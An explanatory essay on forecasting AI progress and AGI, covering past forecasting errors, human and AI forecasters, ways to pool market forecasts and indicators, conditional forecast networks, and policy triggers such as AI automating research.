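| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts had expected this in 2030 and superforecasters in 2035. On that question the experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than they would have scored by answering 50%.

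All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are not four independent failures. If ten events each have a 30% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is about 1 in 170,000 if they are independent, but 30% if one trend drives them all. The tournament is therefore strong evidence that its participants underestimated language models in 2022, but weaker evidence that forecasters always underestimate AI.

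The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of AI experts it surveys repeatedly. Most of the panel's questions concern 2027 or later, so it is too early to tell whether experts have corrected the mistake. In a comment on *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert 2026), Yarrow Bouchard doubts that such surveys matter much, because small changes in wording can hugely change the answers. Bouchard cites one case in which the way a question was posed changed the answer by a factor of 750,000.

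### Do the errors lean one way?

Across all technologies, forecasts don't seem to be consistently too early or too late. Mullins and Fye both found that events were about as likely to come earlier than predicted as later.

In AI, forecasters seem to have underestimated how fast systems would pass individual tests, and overestimated how soon one system would meet a whole list of requirements or a company would announce AGI. AI passed individual tests much earlier than the tournament's participants expected. But Polymarket and Kalshi put too high a probability on OpenAI announcing AGI in 2025, and the Metaculus forecast date for weak AGI slipped by almost two years while models improved.

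Revenue forecasts have mostly been too low. In early 2021, Metaculus users were about evenly split on whether OpenAI's GPT models would earn $1 billion by a set date, and by 2024 the company was earning several times that a year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published an extrapolation that looked extreme, implying about $65 billion in annualized revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of October 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone reached $131 billion, although part of the gap arose because the project's starting figure was too low.

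More cautious methods did worse. A commenter on Schubert's essay quotes a late-2025 projection for OpenAI. It assumed that growth would slow as it had at other software companies, where the growth rate fell by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. A few months later, Anthropic tripled its revenue in a quarter. Extrapolating from that quarter, however, would have produced a larger error in the other direction. At that pace, Anthropic's revenue would have passed $270 billion in early October, but it was $81 billion at the end of the month. The commenter had warned in May against projecting such growth over the rest of the year.

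With compute the error went the other way, since no known training run had surpassed Grok 4's by September 2026.

These errors are easier to compare in units of time. Revenue was about six months ahead of the AI Futures Project's extrapolation, and the largest known training run was about 14 months behind trend. The olympiad gold came five to ten years before the tournament's median dates. This suggests that revenue and compute are easier to forecast than capabilities, which fits the record of cost curves. But the tournament predates ChatGPT, and later forecasts have had much better data.

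Bouchard objects that extending a revenue curve without explaining why it should continue is "mysticism", and that nobody picks shares this way. The hindcasts partly answer this objection, because Farmer and Lafond forecast costs without information about what caused each trend, and their errors were of a predictable size. But they forecast unit costs, which mostly decline slowly for decades. Leaving out causes is riskier when forecasting AI companies' revenue, because revenue depends on how many customers are left to win and these companies have only a few years of data.

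### People, crowds and AI systems

Professional forecasters were still more accurate than AI in 2025. In four quarterly tournaments on Metaculus between July 2024 and June 2025, a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots every time, although one of the four leads could have been due to chance. On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, compared with 0.101 for the best language model (lower is better). By then, AI was already forecasting better than the median member of the public.

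By mid-2026 the gap between human and bot forecasters was small. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes the Metaculus Cup, in which people and bots answer about 50 questions each season. In the spring, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Partway through the summer contest, that bot was in 40th place, while two people and two bots from the spring's top ten were in the top ten again.

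Such swings are normal with 50 questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 80% each time, luck typically moves their average Brier score by about 0.03, which is more than the gap between superforecasters and the best model on ForecastBench. Contestants who answer the same questions share some of this luck, so their relative positions are a little more reliable than their scores.

Preseen's founder said that the company's AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Astral Codex Ten accepts this claim but doesn't treat it as proof that the AI has better judgment than the best people, because a bot can check hundreds of small markets every week and bet on each mistake before anyone else notices. The founder did not expect to repeat the gain, because the AI had already made most of the easy profits.

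Many claims that AI beats superforecasters come from tests on questions that have already resolved, where researchers try to hide the answers from the model. These tests are fast, but a search engine may return an article from after the deadline, or the model may have learned the outcome in training. If a model with a true Brier score of 0.20 finds the answer to one question in 20, its score improves to 0.19, which could be enough to overtake a better forecaster. Live tests avoid such leaks because nobody knows the answers yet, but they take months.

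Hindcasts of cost curves are less exposed to the problem because the formula uses only data up to the chosen year. But researchers still know which technologies became important enough for someone to record their prices.

AI forecasters are cheap enough to use on questions about the distant future. For $8, one estimated a 7% chance that colds in the United States would become half as common by 2040. Preseen's AI estimated 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5% to 10%. Their agreement is some evidence of good reasoning, but systems that use similar language models and the same websites would tend to agree anyway, and nobody will know before 2040 whether the estimates were good.

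Astral Codex Ten also asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, verified by monitoring data centers. They gave probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The writer, who supports such a treaty, was not persuaded, partly because AI experts have sometimes forecast AI better than superforecasters have. The tournament's figures support this, though even the experts gave the actual results an average probability of only 25%. It is reasonable to reject a forecast because it concerns an unusual event, but someone who simply disliked the answer would reject it too.

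The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained forecasters on events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. Metaculus users gave a 95% probability to a bot winning one of the Cups before 2030, but bots would have to keep beating the best human forecasters by a wide margin to disprove Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction.

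### From short questions to AGI

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has run some of the most careful studies of forecasting, but most questions in his best-known tournament resolved within six months. In an earlier study, experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they forecast three to five years ahead, although Open Philanthropy found the drop smaller than people often claim. A forecaster who does well over six months may just be good at following the news, which helps less in predicting an event several years away.

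A good record on short questions shows that a forecaster handles probabilities sensibly, reads resolution criteria and updates on evidence. It also makes their forecasts of indicators more trustworthy, because many of the events used as indicators resolve within a year or two. It is much weaker evidence that the forecaster can judge how strongly those events are connected to AGI.

In the invented example, AGI has a 30% probability, calculated from three figures. The table changes each of them by ten percentage points.

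| Change | Probability of AGI |
|---|---|
| Indicator event: 30% instead of 20% | 34% |
| AGI if the event happens: 50% instead of 60% | 28% |
| AGI if it does not: 12.5% instead of 22.5% | 22% |

Resolved questions can show whether a forecaster's probabilities for events like the indicator tend to be right. The figure in the last row has the largest effect, but no forecaster has a track record of estimating it, because it depends on how AGI could arrive without the expected warning.

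## Combining markets and indicators into one forecast

A forecaster can turn market prices, platform forecasts and indicators into a single probability of AGI in seven steps:

1. Fix the target. Write down what counts as AGI, the deadline and who will judge.
2. Collect forecasts from several sources, adjust each to that definition, and pool them.
3. Choose a few indicators with a high value of information. Give each a threshold, a date and a source for the figure.
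4. For each indicator, write down the probability of AGI if the event happens and if it doesn't.
5. Check that the two probabilities, weighted by the chance of the event, average to the starting forecast.
6. Update when the event happens or its date passes.
7. Keep every version of the forecast with its date and reasons, and score the parts that resolve.

### The starting forecast

Suppose we want to forecast whether AI will be able to do most intellectual work about as well as people before 2029. Three sources from 2026 give forecasts for that deadline, but each is about a different event. The adjustments in the last column are invented.

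| Source | Original forecast | Difference from the target | Adjusted forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 29% | Requires every intellectual task | 31% |
| Metaculus, general AI | 32% | Also requires a robotics task | 36% |
| Kalshi, any company | 64% | Requires only an announcement | 23% |

The Kalshi adjustment gives a 23% chance of AGI before 2029 (0.64 × 30% + 0.36 × 10%). It assumes that the chance is 30% if a company announces AGI by then and 10% if none does.

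The original forecasts average 42%, but this average is not the probability of any event. Adding a second contract on announcements would raise it even if nothing about AI changed. The adjusted forecasts average 30%, which is the starting figure in the invented example. To get a distribution, the forecaster repeats the step for other deadlines.

Another way to pool forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root for two sources, the cube root for three, and so on. This also gives about 30% here, because the adjusted forecasts are close together. The two methods differ more when sources disagree. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the average probability is 30%. The odds are 1/9 and 1, and the square root of their product is 1/3, which is a probability of 25%. If the lower forecast is 1% instead, averaging the probabilities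 gives 25.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

Averaging odds gives a lot of weight to sources that are nearly certain. That makes sense if those sources have a good track record, but nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI. Averaging probabilities is therefore safer, especially for a forecaster who thinks one of the sources is about right but doesn't know which.

Neither method adds up separate evidence. If two people start at 30% and each learns a different fact with a likelihood ratio of 2, both will say 46%, and any average of their forecasts will also be 46%. Someone who knew both facts and had reason to think them independent would say 63%.

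Sources with better track records deserve more weight. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which the Metaculus crowd forecast AI benchmarks better than a group of superforecasters. But they consider extending such weights to distant questions an open problem.

### Two indicators that overlap

In the example, the first indicator event is that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic triples from $131 billion in October 2026 to $393 billion in October 2027. The forecaster gives this a 20% chance, and gives AGI a 60% chance if revenue triples and 22.5% if it doesn't. The second event is that, by the end of 2027, a known training run uses ten times as much compute as Grok 4's. On its own, this event has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it would raise the forecast from 30% to 46%.

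Suppose revenue triples, which raises the forecast to 60%, or odds of 1.5. Then a company announces the large training run. If the two events were independent evidence, the odds would double to 3 and the probability would rise to 75%.

However, AI indicators tend to move together. Investment pays for compute, compute makes models more capable, and capable models bring in revenue. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a feedback loop in which that revenue then pays for more compute. Companies that have tripled their revenue can afford a much larger training run whether or not AGI is near, so the run adds little evidence of AGI beyond the revenue itself. If its likelihood ratio is only 1.1 once the forecaster knows about the revenue, the odds rise to 1.65 and the probability to 62%.

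The mistake gets worse with more indicators. Five events with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the forecast from 30% to 93% if they were independent. If the ratio were 2 for the first and 1.1 for each of the other four, the forecast would be 56%.

Expert commentary overlaps in the same way. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's November assessment of Anthropic the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts mainly because of the same assessment. Someone who has already read the assessment gets new arguments from these two reactions but little new evidence. Mowshowitz made only minor changes because he had already expected the acceleration.

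### A small network of conditional forecasts

Molly treats conditional forecasts as parts of a model. The forecaster starts with the target, adds questions whose answers would change its probability, and then asks what would affect the answers to those questions. Each probability is a parameter that others can examine and dispute.

To allow for the overlap, the forecaster makes the probability of the compute event depend on revenue as well as on AGI. This requires four probabilities instead of two.

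| | Chance of the compute event with AGI before 2029 | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue triples | 88% | 80% |
| Revenue does not triple | 17% | 15% |

The likelihood ratio is about 1.1 in both rows. The compute event has a ratio of 2 on its own only because revenue is more likely to triple in futures with AGI, and a large run usually follows when revenue triples.

The network gives a forecast for every combination of results.

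| Revenue triples | Compute event | Chance of this combination | AGI before 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 17% | 62% |
| Yes | No | 3% | 47% |
| No | Yes | 12% | 25% |
| No | No | 68% | 22% |

The four forecasts average 30% when each is weighted by the chance of its scenario. Once revenue has tripled, the compute event has an 85% chance of happening, so the forecast would change much more if the event didn't happen than if it did.

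This network needs seven numbers. A network with ten indicators, each linked to AGI and all but the first also linked to one other indicator, would need 39. It is better to use a few indicators and think carefully about each number.

Networks also help people find out why they disagree. Molly points out that one person may see two questions as nearly the same while another sees them as separate, and suggests that each person forecast with the other's network. Molly also excludes questions whose criteria overlap with the target's, because a question like "AGI arrives and earns $1 trillion" would look very informative but explain nothing.

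AI can suggest candidate questions for the network. In a small contest at a 2023 forecasting conference, judges who didn't know who had written each question rated those from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those from the human participants.

### When an indicator fails to happen

If revenue has not tripled by the end of October 2027, the forecast falls to 22.5%. Most of that fall should come before the deadline. Suppose that revenue, if it triples, is equally likely to do so in the first or second half of the year. If it has not tripled after six months, 24 of the 30 futures with AGI and 66 of the 70 without AGI remain possible, so the forecast should be 24/90, or about 27%.

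An event that happens two months late still counts as evidence. The forecaster should estimate how likely a late tripling was with and without AGI, rather than leave the forecast at 22.5% or automatically raise it to 60%. This estimate is easier to make honestly before the deadline.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. The best models fell far short of that. But the horizon was doubling about every 135 days, compared with about 210 days historically, so the shortfall was evidence against very fast progress but not against some acceleration.

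METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. At the 2025 pace, models would have reached eight hours eight months after GPT-5, but Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark in less than six.

A missing measurement does not show that an event failed to happen. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few hard tasks. If no reliable figure exists, the forecaster should leave the forecast unchanged or find another measure.

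### Keeping a record

Writing down a full range makes it easier to see how wrong a forecast was. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) calls the forecast much too conservative. The measurement had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was a reason to revise the forecast but not to treat 12 hours as precise.

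Later evidence supports her revision. Naam's 80% horizon for September is 26.7 hours, which implies a 50% horizon of about 107 hours if β is 1 in METR's formula.

In the worked example, the forecaster gave the revenue event a 20% chance, and it happened, for a Brier score of 0.64. The forecaster then gave the compute event an 85% chance, and it happened too, for a score of 0.02. In 2029, the final forecast of 62% will score 0.14 if AGI has arrived and 0.38 if it hasn't.

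### Triggers for action

In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues proposed two main triggers for rethinking plans: AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own, and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

Different policies should depend on different evidence. Security measures should take effect when a model first shows a dangerous ability, even before its release. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are visible, but governments have to build the programs in advance.

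They also warn against triggers that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional exams and other tests that once seemed remarkable, and policy has changed little. People find it hard to choose the right threshold in advance, and they disagree about how much it matters once AI crosses it. A trigger that requires officials to meet and reconsider their plans is therefore more practical than one that puts a particular law into force.

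By December 2026, AI had met the first trigger for at least some projects. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* tests whether AI can rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251, and the best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that the work would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have memorized some of the original code during training, although Epoch AI doubts that memorization explains most of the benchmark's results.

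AI is less reliable when a project keeps changing:

- Catasta (2026), in *ViBench 2.0*, had models build 17 web products through 241 successive requests. The three strongest passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. In one model family, the success rate on the public products rose from 3% to 53% over three releases.
- Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave models chains of 5 to 15 tasks, each of which would take hours and built on the model's earlier code. The best model solved 18.5% of the chains. For a chain of ten equally hard steps, that is what a success rate of 84% per step would produce.

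In June, METR (2026) thought that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. RAND's first trigger doesn't specify a success rate, so officials could reasonably disagree about whether AI has met the trigger.

The evidence on the second trigger is harder to interpret because nobody outside the companies can measure what share of research AI has automated. If AI did a share s of researchers' work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the researchers would work 1/(1 − s) times as fast. A share of 50% would double their speed.

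Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast with AI, which would mean a share of 90%. She starts from METR's finding that overall progress had doubled. Training compute did not cause the change, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. Better algorithms require experiments as well as labor, so she squares that figure to get a labor speed-up of four to nine. She then raises it to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. The OpenAI survey that Tadepalli used implies a speed-up of only 1.3 and a share of 23%.

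AI may therefore have met the second trigger at Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Full automation is a much stricter standard, and METR (2026) thinks it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research.

Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold, which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, plausibly because of AI. Cotra thought on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic announced in its amended securities filing that it had, based on what it expected from future models. Including expectations makes a threshold more useful as an early warning, but it also means that whether the threshold has been met can depend on the company's own forecast.

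### Common errors

Most mistakes leave signs that a forecaster can find in the record:

- Counting overlapping indicators separately. The forecast jumps every time a related figure comes out, and a few good quarters bring it close to 100%.
- Confusing the probability of AGI given the event with the probability of the event given AGI. The numbers stop averaging to the starting forecast. In the example, using 40% instead of 60% gives 26%, not 30%.
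- Planning only for events that happen. Successes raise the forecast, but missed deadlines never lower it.
- Pooling different definitions. The forecast changes when someone adds or removes a source, even on a day without news.
- Changing a threshold after seeing the result. The saved versions show that the question changed, usually in a way that protects the old forecast.
- Treating noise as news. The forecast follows changes that are smaller than the measurement's margin of error.
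- Updating too little each time. The revisions keep going in the same direction. If each revision is equally likely to go up or down, five in a row will go the same way only one time in 16.
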